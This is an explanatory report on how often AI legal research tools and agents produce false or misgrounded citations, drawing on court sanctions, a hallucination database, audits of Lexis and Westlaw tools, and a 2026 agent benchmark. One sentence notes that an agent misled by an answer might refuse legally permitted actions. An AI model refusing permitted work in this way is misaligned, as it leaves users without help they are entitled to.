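According to Howe, a staff member uploaded documents from the trial court, CoCounsel produced a first draft, and Howe then worked on it for six hours. He conceded that AI had produced the false quotations and that he had not verified the draft properly. The opinion does not reproduce CoCounsel's draft, so its account of where the errors came from depends on Howe's statements. The judges removed him from the case, denied him payment for the appeal and referred him for possible discipline. They also warned that lawyers must check the output even of tools from trusted legal publishers. Measuring how often such tools make these mistakes requires testing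 them on a known set of questions, because one case cannot show a rate.

### Charlotin's database

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer, keeps a public database of rulings that involve AI hallucinations. On 30 May 2026 it held 1,522 cases. Soon afterwards, The Straits Times reported a total of 1,600 from 35 countries, including 1,116 from the United States and 173 from Canada.

Charlotin normally includes a ruling in his database only if the court found or implied that someone relied on false material from a generative AI tool. An accusation by the other side is not usually enough, though he includes some rulings in which AI use was alleged but never confirmed. Other people send him many of the cases.

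The database's page does not give overall totals by type of error, filer or tool. The 50 newest entries at the end of May give a rough idea of the breakdown, but they cover only rulings dated 19 to 29 May, so they may not be typical of the rest. An entry can list more than one type of error.

| The 50 newest entries, 30 May 2026 | Entries |
|---|---|
| Filed by people without a lawyer | 30 |
| Filed by lawyers | 20 |
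| Something fabricated, usually a case | 42 |
| A real source misrepresented | 28 |
| A false quotation | 14 |
| Misrepresentation and no other error | 1 |
| A named tool | 6 |

Six entries name a tool. ChatGPT appears in three of them, Fastcase in two (once with Google's AI) and DeepSeek in one. In the other entries, the tool is unidentified or the ruling only implies that someone used AI. Five entries list a payment, from 100 Canadian dollars to $22,749.

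One entry, for the California appeal *H. C. v. Contreras*, lists both a lawyer and a judge as users of AI. It records a fabricated case and a misrepresented legal rule, errors that a judge can evidently miss. The appeals court reversed the judgment.

### What the count leaves out

The database cannot be used to calculate an error rate because nobody knows how many filings involve AI research. A thousand flagged filings would be 1% of 100,000 AI-assisted filings but only 0.1% of a million. The Straits Times reports that hallucinations in court filings rose eightfold in a year in Charlotin's data. This could have happened even if the tools were improving, because more lawyers and litigants may have been using AI, judges may have become better at spotting false citations, or more people may have been sending Charlotin examples.

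Comparisons between tools are also unreliable. The newspaper adds that ChatGPT is behind the most cases and that the data suggests specialist legal tools are more reliable. That may be true, but a popular chatbot would lead the list even if it made fewer errors per filing than any other product. Lawyers who use specialist tools may also check their work more carefully than people who represent themselves.

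Charlotin can only include errors that somebody noticed. In *Farris*, a file name helped expose the problem with the brief, and in *Flycatcher*, a co-defendant's lawyer did the checking. Some cases have nobody to do this. In Mississippi, for example, Judge Sharion Aycock sanctioned lawyers on both sides of one lawsuit for AI-assisted briefs that cited non-existent cases.

Misstated cases are also harder to notice than fabricated ones. Suppose briefs misstate real cases twice as often as they fabricate cases, but courts are only a tenth as likely to catch a misstatement. The rulings would then cover five fabricated cases for every misstated one.

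The way judges define their terms adds to the imbalance. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Finds AI Hallucinations in Filing by Former State Senate Candidate* covers *Jimenez-Fogarty v. Fogarty*, in which a New York magistrate judge fined a lawyer $2,500. The judge listed only citations that were "completely made up" and left out real cases on the right topic whose holdings the lawyer had completely mischaracterised, though he called such citations grossly misleading. That was sensible for deciding a penalty, because a mischaracterised holding might be an honest mistake, while an invented case leaves little room for argument. But it makes such rulings a poor guide to how often research misreads the law. Only one of the 50 recent entries in Charlotin's database records misrepresentation alone, although Liu and colleagues found that the 2023 models often misstated the holdings of real cases.

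### False citations and wrong conclusions

A claim supported by a false citation may still be true. Charlotin told The Straits Times that some lawyers win despite the hallucinations in their briefs because they were right on the merits. The Louisiana judge granted part of the motion that Claude had helped to write. In *Farris*, the judges left the appeal undecided and ordered new briefs from another lawyer, who may still win it. Park lost her appeal, but Law360's *2nd Circ. Rebukes Atty For Fake Citation In Latest AI Blunder* reports that she lost because she had repeatedly and wilfully ignored the trial court's orders to disclose evidence, not because of the fake citation.

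A legal conclusion can also be wrong when every citation is real. The losing side in a lawsuit has often cited real cases accurately, and Judge Castel noted that a legal statement is not sanctionable merely because it is incorrect. The trial judge who granted Amazon's injunction against Perplexity in March 2026 relied on real authority, and the Ninth Circuit still vacated her order. Charlotin would have no reason to list that order in his database. An AI agent that had adopted her reasoning would have cited its sources accurately, but its answer would have been wrong in California by August.

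The severity of a sanction is a poor guide to how badly a filing misstated the law. The lawyers in *Mata* cited six invented cases and were fined $5,000 in total. Failla imposed the harsher sanction of default judgment on Feldman's client, largely because Feldman kept filing false citations after repeated warnings.

Suppose the shopping agent asks a model in September 2026 whether its maker "accesses" Amazon's site when only the user's browser contacts it. The model answers "probably not" and cites an invented decision. The answer matches the Ninth Circuit's August ruling, so it is probably right for California, but the agent has no good reason to believe it yet. If the agent discovers that the case is fake, it should be as unsure as it was before it saw the citation, but it should not conclude that the opposite answer is correct. If a thorough search then found no real support, that would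 count somewhat against the answer, though here a competent search would find the August opinion.

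## Research tools that search a legal database before answering

Most commercial legal research tools search a database first and have the model answer from the results, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Magesh and colleagues compare this to an open-book exam, and answering from memory to a closed-book one. Having the text of real cases to copy from should make a model much less likely to invent one. But the passage that most resembles a legal question may come from the wrong state, an overruled decision, or a judge's account of the losing side's argument.

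### From the question to the linked answer

A RAG system has to turn a question in ordinary language into a search, which in law can take legal analysis. One question in Magesh and colleagues' test asked whether a court should grant an airline's motion to dismiss a lawsuit over a death in a plane crash. A lawyer would have worked out before searching that the answer depends on the law of negligence. Ask Practical Law AI, a Thomson Reuters tool, instead retrieved material on motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases.

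The system then looks for matching documents. Some systems match words, while others compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. Both methods can retrieve irrelevant documents that use similar language. When Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI, LexisNexis's research tool, about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal cases, it relied on a source that defined "moral turpitude", an unrelated legal term. A system that always retrieves the closest few documents will do so even when none of them answers the question, so the search results for an open question can look much like those for a settled one.

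The tool then ranks the documents it has found. In most fields the best match is the document closest to the topic, but in law the court and the date also matter. In the shopping agent's question, for example, the March 2026 injunction against Perplexity and the August opinion that cancelled it have the same parties, the same facts and much the same vocabulary. Text similarity gives no basis for ranking the August opinion higher. The system needs separate information about which court decided each case, when, and what happened afterwards. The big publishers have this information. Westlaw, for instance, puts a red flag on a case that is no longer good law on at least one point. The flag alone doesn't show whether the case is still good law on the point the user cares about.

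Procedural posture, the stage a lawsuit had reached when the judge ruled, is harder to rank by. A judge deciding a motion to dismiss normally assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true. If the judge denies the motion, the lawsuit continues, but the plaintiff has not yet proved those claims. A few sentences from such a ruling can read like a final judgment.

The model usually works from excerpts, and an excerpt may leave out the court, the date or the stage of the case. When asked about a deadline in bankruptcy court, Lexis+ AI described a case about deadlines in tax court. The excerpt may have lacked the information showing that the case did not apply, or the model may have failed to use it. Magesh and colleagues could not tell which, because the tools list the documents they retrieve but do not show which parts the model receives.

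The model can misread a passage even when the search finds the right one. In *Bragg v. Linden Research*, the judge recounted that the company behind the online game *Second Life* had announced it would recognise its players' intellectual property. Westlaw's tool attributed that recognition to the court.

Finally, the system attaches links to its sources. A working link proves that the document exists. In an answer about searching a car when the driver has no identification, Lexis+ AI presented a California decision called *Arturo D.* as good law and linked to *People v. Lopez*. *Lopez* is real and still in force, but it is the case that overturned *Arturo D.*

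Westlaw's tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the system wrote its sentences first, then added citations, leaving out any case with a red flag. If so, a feature meant to keep bad cases out of the answer left the bad rule in and hid the red flag that would have warned readers about it.

### The Stanford audit of 2024

The companies selling these tools claimed that they rarely or never hallucinate. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Casetext, which Thomson Reuters bought, claimed that its CoCounsel (the tool behind the brief in *Farris*) did not make up facts. Mike Dahn, who runs product management for Westlaw, told an interviewer that RAG "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero".

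Magesh and colleagues, most of them at Stanford, checked such claims by testing three products: Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, and Ask Practical Law AI, which searches only Thomson Reuters' own library of practice guides and similar material. For comparison, they ran GPT-4 without a database and told it to cite cases and not to hedge. They registered their 202 questions publicly on 22 March 2024, before the main test, to show that they had not chosen questions the tools had already failed.

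Eighty of the questions were general legal research, including practice questions for the bar exam. Another 70 asked about law that varies by place or over time, such as a point on which the circuits disagree or a rule that a court had recently changed. Thirty asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion. The remaining 22 had false premises, such as a request for a case holding that a pedestrian commits theft by absorbing sunlight that would have reached someone's solar panels.

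The researchers graded every answer by hand. A single false statement made an answer incorrect. If an answer was correct, they then checked its sources. An answer was "grounded" if it cited relevant law that supported its main claims, "misgrounded" if the cited source did not support the claim or did not apply, and "ungrounded" if it lacked citations. They counted incorrect and misgrounded answers as hallucinations, refusals and ungrounded answers as incomplete, and only correct, grounded answers as accurate. An extra grader, who had not seen the original labels, regraded 48 answers and agreed on the final category 85% of the time.

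These percentages come from the paper's counts. The last column leaves out incomplete answers.

| Tool, spring 2024 | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, among complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 63% | 17% | 46% |
| GPT-4, no database | 49% | 8% | 43% | 47% |

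Ask Practical Law AI looks as safe as Lexis+ AI in the third column only because it rarely gave a complete answer. When they gave complete answers, Ask Practical Law AI and Westlaw's tool were wrong or misgrounded about as often as GPT-4 was without searching a database, and Lexis+ AI was clearly more reliable than all three.

Each task had few questions, but the results suggest where a database helps. On 30 questions about circuit splits and recent changes in the law, GPT-4 hallucinated 21 times, Westlaw's tool 12 times, Ask Practical Law AI 10 times and Lexis+ AI 6 times. On 20 questions about well-established rules, such as the four factors of fair use in copyright law, GPT-4 hallucinated once and Westlaw's tool nine times. As with famous cases, a model can usually recall such rules without looking them up. Westlaw's tool also wrote the longest answers, averaging 350 words against 219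 for Lexis+ AI, and longer answers had more chances to fail because one false statement was enough. An agent's question about a recent appellate ruling is much more like a question about a circuit split than one about fair use.

The tools handled false premises fairly well, unlike most of the 2023 models that Dahl and colleagues tested. When a question assumed the wrong time limit for a type of whistleblower claim, Lexis+ AI corrected the error and cited the amended statute. However, the researchers graded only these questions leniently, also accepting answers that reported finding nothing relevant.

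### What caused the errors

Magesh and colleagues compared the retrieved documents with the answers and sorted the hallucinations by likely cause. A hallucination could have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Contributing cause, as a share of hallucinated answers | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search missed the best sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
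| Source did not apply (wrong court, wrong statute, overruled) | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Error in reasoning or reading | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| Going along with the user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

Westlaw's tool often found useful documents and then misread them. Better search would not have fixed most of those answers.

One short exchange combined several of these failures. The researchers asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. The tool offered *Luther v. Locke*, a real order from a federal trial court in Virginia. The order is only about 900 words long, uses the word "judge" nine times, and has a plaintiff named William Luther, so the researchers think the search picked it because its text resembled the query. The model then credited the order to Wilgarten, and its next sentence implied that a Judge Ellis had made the decision. A Judge Brinkema wrote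 the order, which was about an earlier decision by Ellis. The order was not notable either, since only one decision outside the same litigation had cited it.

Some errors made a settled question look open. When asked about retaliation against employees who take family or medical leave, Lexis+ AI answered that the Eleventh Circuit had not definitively chosen a standard of causation. It cited *Lapham v. Walgreen* and two trial-court rulings that reached the opposite conclusion. *Lapham* controls because it is a decision of the Eleventh Circuit itself, and it is newer than both rulings. The tool had found the right case but treated it as one opinion among several. An agent that relied on this answer would have stayed in doubt about a question that *Lapham* resolved. This is less dangerous than false certainty, but the agent might refuse to do something the law allows.

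### Thomson Reuters objects

The first version of the study, released in May 2024, covered only Lexis+ AI, Ask Practical Law AI and GPT-4. In *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses*, LexisNexis promoted the finding that Lexis+ AI gave accurate answers more than three times as often as Ask Practical Law AI.

Thomson Reuters objected that the researchers had tested the wrong product. Its *AI on Trial Legal Products and Their Intended Use* said that the company had designed Ask Practical Law AI to find material in its practice guides and decline questions outside them, and that customers should use Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research for cases and statutes. LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) added that the study had twice quoted Dahn's "nearly zero" remark without mentioning that it referred to AI-Assisted Research,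 which the researchers had not tested.

This criticism of the comparison was fair, and it explains most of the tool's incomplete answers, but not the errors in the answers the tool did give. The researchers report that Thomson Reuters turned down three requests for access to the other product and granted access only after they released their results. The company says it provided access in the days before publication, when it was offered an advance look at the paper. A company statement in Artificial Lawyer's *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024) confirms that the team had access by 24 May.

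The researchers ran their questions on AI-Assisted Research between 23 and 27 May and added the results in a revision dated 3 June. AI-Assisted Research was accurate about twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI, but it also hallucinated about twice as often.

Dahn replied that internal testing showed about 90% accuracy "based on how our customers use it", according to Artificial Lawyer's *Thomson Reuters Contradicts Stanford GenAI Study* (2024). His figure and Stanford's 42% could both be correct if customers mostly ask easier questions, or if the company graded incomplete answers and small errors more leniently. Magesh and colleagues deliberately chose hard questions to find out whether RAG had solved the problem, and did not claim to have measured the error rate in everyday use.

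The audit covers products from spring 2024. LexisNexis released a second generation of its tool soon after the tests, and Westlaw's tool appears to have run on GPT-4.

### Lawyers against four products in 2025

*VLAIR*, a study released by the testing company Vals AI in October 2025, compared AI tools with human lawyers, which the Stanford audit did not do. Six law firms helped to write 200 questions about US law, with model answers and expected sources, and Vals AI later dropped one faulty question. A US law firm provided lawyers experienced in research, who had two weeks to answer and could use any resource except generative AI. In July 2025, Vals AI put the same questions to ChatGPT, which searches the web, and to three specialist products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage.

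At least two lawyers or law librarians graded each answer without knowing who or what had produced it. Accuracy made up 50% of the score. Another 40% measured "authoritativeness", meaning whether the answer cited relevant, valid sources, including those in the model answer. The last 10% measured whether the answer was clear enough to send to a colleague or client.

The lawyers scored 69% overall, and the four products scored between 74% and 78%. On accuracy alone, the lawyers averaged 71%, according to LawNext, while every product scored within about two points of 80%. ChatGPT was as accurate as the specialist products but scored lower for its sources, at 70% compared with their average of 76%.

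Lawyers did better on four of the ten types of question. Vals AI attributes their advantage to the need for context, complex comparisons between jurisdictions, and judgement. LawNext gives the examples of distinguishing similar precedents and reconciling conflicting authorities. Resolving doubts about interpretation often requires these skills. The lawyers' lead was modest, averaging 9 points on the individual questions where they scored higher, compared with a 31-point average lead for the AI products on those where the AI products did.

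One question was whether California law allows someone to cancel a deal or claim triple damages if a "sponsor" sells through an unlicensed broker. The lawyers recognised it as a question about selling securities and scored 100%. The products' scores ranged from 3% to 80%, as some mistook it for a question about real estate and some cited the wrong provisions. On another question, about whether the Federal Trade Commission can regulate nonprofit organisations, the lawyers scored 18% and every product scored at least 80%. The lawyers' answer was short and skipped the exceptions, so their low scores may partly reflect a habit of writing briefly, as Vals AI acknowledges.

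Scores averaged 14 points lower on questions that involved more than one jurisdiction, though there were only 14 such questions and ChatGPT did no worse on them. One of these questions was how many states require hospitals to use a standard application form for financial assistance. None of the three specialist products identified Colorado, whose legislature had repealed its law effective that same July.

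Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* pointed out on the day of release that the biggest companies were missing from the benchmark. Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis did not take part and gave LawNext no reason. vLex, another large provider, agreed to take part and then withdrew, saying that the test did not suit enterprise products. Vals AI lets any company withdraw its product before publication, so the published scores may come from the products that did best. Vals AI also discloses that at least one participant is its customer.

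### Why both studies can be right

A leading product had a 33% hallucination rate in 2024, yet cheap rivals beat lawyers in 2025. The two teams tested different products, the models behind the later ones had another year of development, and the teams counted different things.

A Stanford grader would have marked a whole answer as a hallucination for getting one minor detail wrong, even if it reached the right conclusion and cited all the expected cases. Under the Vals rules, the same answer would lose only one of three points for accuracy and score 83%, which is higher than any product's average.

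If a flawed answer loses between one point and all three, an average accuracy of 80% means that between 20% and 60% of the answers were flawed. Some of those will have left something out rather than stated something false. The Stanford test's results are within this range, with 35% of Lexis+ AI's answers and 58% of those from Westlaw's tool falling short of accurate.

The studies also used different kinds of questions. Magesh and colleagues looked for areas where the law varies or had just changed, while Vals AI asked for typical questions from private practice. Vals AI also attached a note on where to search, such as "Search federal case law to answer this question." With that note, the tool has less ranking of sources to do itself. An agent that doesn't yet know which state's law applies would not have this help.

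The lawyers' scores give context for the Stanford results, since people also make mistakes in research. But a lawyer's 69% and a product's 78% reflect different patterns of error. Vals AI found that the lawyers had fewer answers that scored zero and more that earned partial credit. For an agent about to act on a single answer, the chance that it is completely wrong matters more than the average score.

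### When people work with AI

Lawyers normally use these tools as assistants, so the quality of the final work also depends on what the person does with the output. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) summarises several controlled studies. In one, access to GPT-4 made 59 law students much faster at drafting, with little or no change in the quality of their work. In another, with 206 law students, AI highlighting in legal complaints cut the time needed by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while AI summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. In the paper's own randomised trial, an assistant built for reviewing default judgments in debt-collection cases made reviewers faster and more accurate.

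The difference may arise because highlights direct a reader to the original text, while a summary replaces it. If so, research tools should help most when they lead people to the right page of an opinion. However, these experiments involved drafting and reviewing documents, not finding the law. They don't show how often a lawyer would notice that a linked case held the opposite of what the tool claimed, and an agent working alone has no lawyer to check the case.

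### Tests from 2026

Newer models have not removed the problem. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) tested the tools that Westlaw and LexisNexis sell for comparing the laws of all 50 states, using 1,647 yes-or-no questions about state unemployment insurance. The reference answers came from a survey that US Department of Labor lawyers spend more than six months compiling. Westlaw's tool was right 58% of the time and LexisNexis's 64%. An ordinary RAG system in an earlier study was right 66% or 70% of the time (the paper gives both figures).

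The two commercial tools failed in opposite ways. Westlaw's tool found 91% of the laws that existed, but half of its "yes" answers were wrong. For example, it cited unrelated sections as authority for Alaska to deduct overpaid food stamps from unemployment benefits, which Alaska's statutes do not authorise. LexisNexis's tool found only 29% of the laws, so an agent checking whether a state restricts something would learn very little from that state's absence from the results.

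These scores may be too low. Some of the researchers had helped to build a competing tool, STARA, which scored 83%. The researchers checked its apparent mistakes and found that the government's lawyers had missed some laws. Correcting for this raised STARA's score to 92%. They did not recheck the commercial tools' answers this way. They also had to shorten the background to each question for Westlaw's tool, which accepted only 300 characters.

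Two other studies tested systems that don't come from the big legal publishers. In one, public defenders loaded a small number of relevant briefs into NotebookLM, Google's tool for answering questions about a set of documents, and asked it 100 questions. *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) reports problems in 66% of the answers, including invented citations, wrong references and a failure to deal with legal nuance. This figure is not comparable with Stanford's because it covers more than hallucinations.

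In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) built eight systems from two search methods and four models, and asked each system 317 questions about the GDPR (the EU's data protection law) and a national civil code in French. The best system combined keyword search with GPT-5. Only about 1.5% of the claims in its GDPR answers lacked support, but those answers contained 18 claims on average, and 20% of the answers had at least one unsupported claim. Its civil code answers were shorter, and 8% of them had at least one unsupported claim.

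When Das and colleagues replaced keyword search with embeddings, GPT-5's rates rose to 36% and 22%, while GPT-4's fell. Judging a legal search method or a model therefore requires testing the two together. Only three of the 317 questions depended on jurisdiction or date, so the study barely tests for the errors specific to legal research.

None of these studies measures the general research assistants that Westlaw and LexisNexis sell in 2026. The Stanford audit covers their predecessors, Vals AI could not include them, and Afane and colleagues tested only the survey tools.

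The tests also concentrate on questions with known answers. Vals AI's graders worked from model answers, the government's survey supplied a yes or no, and the Stanford questions about circuit splits called for the law in one named circuit. The tests therefore measure how well a tool answers questions that existing authority can settle. When an agent asks whether its user breaks the law by sending it to a site that has banned the agent, the correct answer is that no court has decided. A high score on any of these tests is weak evidence that a tool would say so rather than present the nearest case as settling the matter.

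## Agents that carry out legal research in many steps

A legal research agent is a language model that chooses its own searches, reads sources and decides when to answer. Unlike a tool that searches only once, it can search again if something seems to be missing. For example, if its first search on the shopping agent question finds the March 2026 injunction against Perplexity, it can search for an appeal and find the August opinion, but it can also answer after finding only the injunction. In a strict test on US law, the best agent so far gave complete, properly sourced answers to a little over half of the questions.

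### The research loop

The model reads the question and a list of tools, then writes a request to use one of them, such as a search for certain words. A program around the model, called a harness, runs the search and adds the results to the model's input. The model reads them and writes its next request. Each round is called a turn and can include several tool requests.

*Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is by four researchers at Vals AI, which also ran the October 2025 comparison of AI products with lawyers. They gave their agents five tools. The first searches the web and returns links with short excerpts. The second searches CourtListener by keyword, plain-language question or citation, and fetches full opinions. The third fetches other web pages, such as a state's online statutes. The harness stores each document under a name the agent picks, and the fourth tool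 answers questions about the stored documents, so the agent can use an opinion too long to read at once. The fifth submits the final answer.

An agent usually starts with a rough plan: which state's law applies, which statute might cover the facts, and what to search for first. It then searches, opens the statutes and cases that look relevant, and asks about particular passages. After each result, it either continues the research or answers.

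When an agent asks a tool about a stored opinion, it may see only the tool's answer and not the passage behind it. If the answer misstates the holding, the agent may base its later searches on that mistake. Agents also have difficulty knowing when to stop, because search results don't show whether the research is complete. The three-hour limit on each question rarely forced the agents to stop. About 95% of runs ended within 50 minutes, and no fully correct answer took longer than 1.9 hours.

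### Three ways to fail one question

One of the benchmark's public questions is about a Virginia company that hauls refrigerated freight. The company chose two trailers from a manufacturer. A financing company bought them for $85,000 each and leased them to the hauler for 60 months, at $2,200 a month per trailer. Before signing, the hauler received a copy of the purchase contract, which included the manufacturer's two-year warranty. Both trailers' compressors failed after four months, and the manufacturer went bankrupt before repairing them. Under the lease, payments are "absolute and unconditional". Can the hauler stop paying, and is the financing company responsible for the trailers?

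The answer depends on Virginia's version of Article 2A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law on leasing goods. Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, concluded that the deal was a "finance lease". The hauler had picked the trailers itself, the financing company had bought them to lease them out, and the hauler had seen the purchase contract before signing. Under the statute, a business's promise to pay under a finance lease becomes irrevocable once it accepts the goods, and the company that leases them out gives no implied warranties. The hauler therefore has to keep paying, and its claim over the compressors is against the bankrupt manufacturer. The doubt is resolvable because anyone who finds the right sections of the statute and applies them correctly can answer both parts of the question.

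The attorneys' rubric for this question has 12 criteria. Opus 4.8 made 38 tool calls and cited eight authorities, all of them real, but its answer missed one criterion. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, made 174 calls, including 117 web searches. Its answer met all 12 criteria but cited no authority, so it failed the benchmark's source check. Grok 4.3, from xAI, searched the web but not CourtListener. Its answer cited three authorities and earned 76% of the available credit.

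These failures would have different consequences for an agent deciding whether to pay the rent. It could probably have relied on Opus 4.8's answer, which Drozdov and colleagues describe as grounded but incomplete. Kimi K2.6's answer was right, but the agent would have had no sources to confirm it with.

Five of the 13 models got full marks, making between 37 and 45 calls each. Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 did not get full marks but were in the same range, with Grok 4.3 making 43 calls according to Vals AI's live leaderboard, *Legal Research Bench* (2026). The number of calls did not separate the complete answers from the others.

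### All-or-nothing grading

Fifteen practising attorneys, with an average of 15 years' experience, wrote and reviewed the benchmark's 413 questions. Each question took them about four hours. They built the questions around new fact patterns so that models could not rely on memorized answers, and added a date to questions where the law might change. Each question comes with a reference answer, a list of sources and a rubric averaging 9.4 criteria. The attorneys included only criteria that a correct answer must meet.

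An answer passes if it meets every criterion and every web address it cites leads to the authority it names. The all-pass rate is the share of questions on which an agent's answer passes. Drozdov and colleagues also report a partial-credit score, which gives more weight to important criteria.

In 2024 the Stanford graders failed an answer for one false statement. An answer fails this benchmark if it lacks one required element, so an agent can presumably pass despite a false statement that no criterion covers. The agents wrote a great deal that the rubrics did not require. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged about 2,320 words per answer, compared with 536 for the attorneys.

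OpenAI's GPT-5.4 grades the answers. To validate it, three attorneys independently graded 341 criteria across 45 answers, and GPT-5.4 agreed with the majority of them 87.4% of the time. Drozdov and colleagues compare this with 83.4% for the attorneys, which their text describes as agreement with the majority and a table note describes as agreement between pairs of attorneys. If the note is right, attorneys agreed with the majority about 92% of the time on average, and GPT-5.4 did slightly worse than a typical attorney. However, each attorney's own vote counts towards the majority, which raises the attorneys' figure. In 86.7% of cases, GPT-5.4 agreed with the majority on whether a whole answer passed. That is high enough to compare groups of models, but it leaves some doubt about any single verdict.

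### Scores with and without tools

Drozdov and colleagues tested 13 models released between February and June 2026. These are the three best and four of the weakest:

| Model | All-pass | Partial credit | All-pass without tools | Turns | Tool calls | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 42.9% | 85.4% | 8.7% | 11.7 | 28.7 | $2.97 |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.0% | 83.4% | 6.8% | 58.5 | 66.8 | $7.34 |
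| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 38.5% | 85.6% | 7.3% | 25.2 | 52.1 | $2.46 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 20.8% | 75.4% | 6.5% | 20.7 | 21.5 | $0.79 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 15.5% | 75.3% | 2.9% | 99.6 | 112.3 | $1.74 |
| Grok 4.3 | 15.3% | 68.8% | 4.1% | 14.1 | 24.4 | $0.24 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 12.6% | 68.0% | 2.2% | 46.6 | 94.4 | $1.90 |

The gaps between Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and between GPT-5.5 and Sonnet 4.6, are small enough to be chance.

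Opus 4.8 earned 85.4% of the available credit but met every criterion on only 42.9% of the questions. All-or-nothing grading tends to produce gaps like this. An agent that met each of nine criteria 85.4% of the time, independently, would meet all nine only 24% of the time. Longer rubrics are harder to pass for the same reason. Across the models, answers met every criterion 41.8% of the time on questions with six criteria or fewer and 15.2% of the time on questions with 13 or more. The 42.9% therefore depends partly on how finely the attorneys divided up each answer, so it is not the chance that Opus 4.8's conclusion is right.

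Missing one of the most heavily weighted criteria is a better sign of a wrong conclusion, because at least one of them in each rubric states the central legal conclusion. Across the 13 models, 29.5% of answers missed at least one of these criteria. Another 4.3% met the whole rubric but failed the source check. By subtraction, about 39% of answers missed only less important criteria.

Some of those smaller omissions could still cause harm. Vals AI argues that a partly correct answer can be more dangerous than a wrong one, because it may seem sound while leaving out a critical point. For example, the rule that made the hauler's payments irrevocable does not apply to consumer leases. An answer that omitted this exception would be right for the hauler but could mislead someone who leased a trailer for family holidays.

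Without tools, all 13 models did much worse. The all-pass rate fell by an average of 22.5 points, and even Opus 4.8, at 8.7%, scored lower than the weakest model with tools. The source check may explain part of the drop, since a model without tools has to recall web addresses from memory. But partial credit also fell by an average of 25.6 points, so the legal content was worse too. Opus 4.8 still earned 63% of the credit without tools, so its answers could look well informed even though few were complete.

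### More searching did not mean better answers

Opus 4.8 scored highest and took the fewest turns of any model, while Kimi K2.6 took more than eight times as many turns and scored 15.5%. Across all 13 models, the all-pass rate was almost unrelated to the number of turns (rank correlation of about −0.1) or tool calls (close to zero), based on calculations from the published figures.

The evidence on cost is less clear. Drozdov and colleagues conclude that higher cost did not predict accuracy either, and GPT-5.5 cost more than twice as much as Opus 4.8 for a slightly lower score. But the three most accurate models were also the three most expensive. The rank correlation between cost and accuracy is about 0.5, which could be chance with so few models.

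Accuracy rose much more consistently with the number of authorities cited in the final answer, with a rank correlation of about 0.9. This is partly because the rubrics require particular authorities. The correlation also fits what Drozdov and colleagues saw in individual runs, where stronger agents read and verified sources instead of repeatedly searching. Opus 4.8 made eight or nine case law searches and about as many web searches per question, while Kimi K2.6 averaged 86 web searches.

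A model may also search for longer because it has not found the answer or has not recognised it, so a long search may sometimes indicate that the research is going badly.

All these comparisons are between different models, so they do not show whether a given model would do better with more time. Each model also answered each question only once. Still, an agent should not become more confident in its answer just because it has made a hundred searches.

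### Questions with conflicting authorities

The benchmark labels 116 questions as "reconciliation", meaning that the agent has to combine several authorities or deal with a conflict between them. The models passed 20.4% of these and 29.9% of the rest, and every model did worse on the reconciliation questions. These questions had slightly fewer rubric criteria, so longer rubrics do not explain the gap. After adjusting for rubric length, the number of required sources and the area of law, Drozdov and colleagues estimate that the odds of passing were 32% lower for reconciliation questions, though the true reduction could be anything from very small to about half.

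The results for narrower types of question are more useful for interpretive doubt, although the samples are small:

| Type of question | Questions | All-pass | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement or disagreement among courts | 27 | 17.9% | 8.5–28.2% |
| Interaction of several bodies of law | 71 | 21.4% | 16.0–27.2% |
| Comparison between jurisdictions | 48 | 21.5% | 14.6–28.8% |
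| Conflicting precedents | 25 | 25.6% | 14.2–37.8% |
| Whether a precedent is still valid | 42 | 29.0% | 20.0–38.7% |
| All questions | 413 | 27.2% | not given |

Agents did worst when they had to work out whether courts agreed. An agent can err by presenting one court's view as settled law or by treating an outlying decision as a real split between courts. The published results do not show which mistake was more common.

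Questions that required resolving a conflict between precedents or checking whether a precedent was still valid were not clearly harder than the average question. The result on validity is encouraging because the commercial tools of 2024 sometimes relied on overruled cases. An agent that can search again has a chance to find the decision that overruled a case.

### Scores in November 2026

By 5 November 2026, the leaderboard covered 91 models. Vals AI says it uses only the 208 questions in its private test set. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first, passing 116 of them (55.77%), and the next three models each passed 115. Opus 4.8 scored 43.75% on the same questions, so the best score had risen by 12 points. The 42.9% for Opus 4.8 covers all 413 questions, so it is not directly comparable with the leaderboard scores.

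Two of those three show again that effort predicts accuracy poorly across models. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 Max and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 both scored 55.29%, but Muse Spark took about five minutes and cost $0.59 per question, while Claude Fable took 57 minutes and cost $23.06.

Scores still varied by area of law. The best score was 45.5% in family law and 80% in health law, although the test set has only 22 family questions and 30 health questions. Reconciliation questions also remained harder, with a pooled all-pass rate of 20.7%, compared with 28.4% for all questions.

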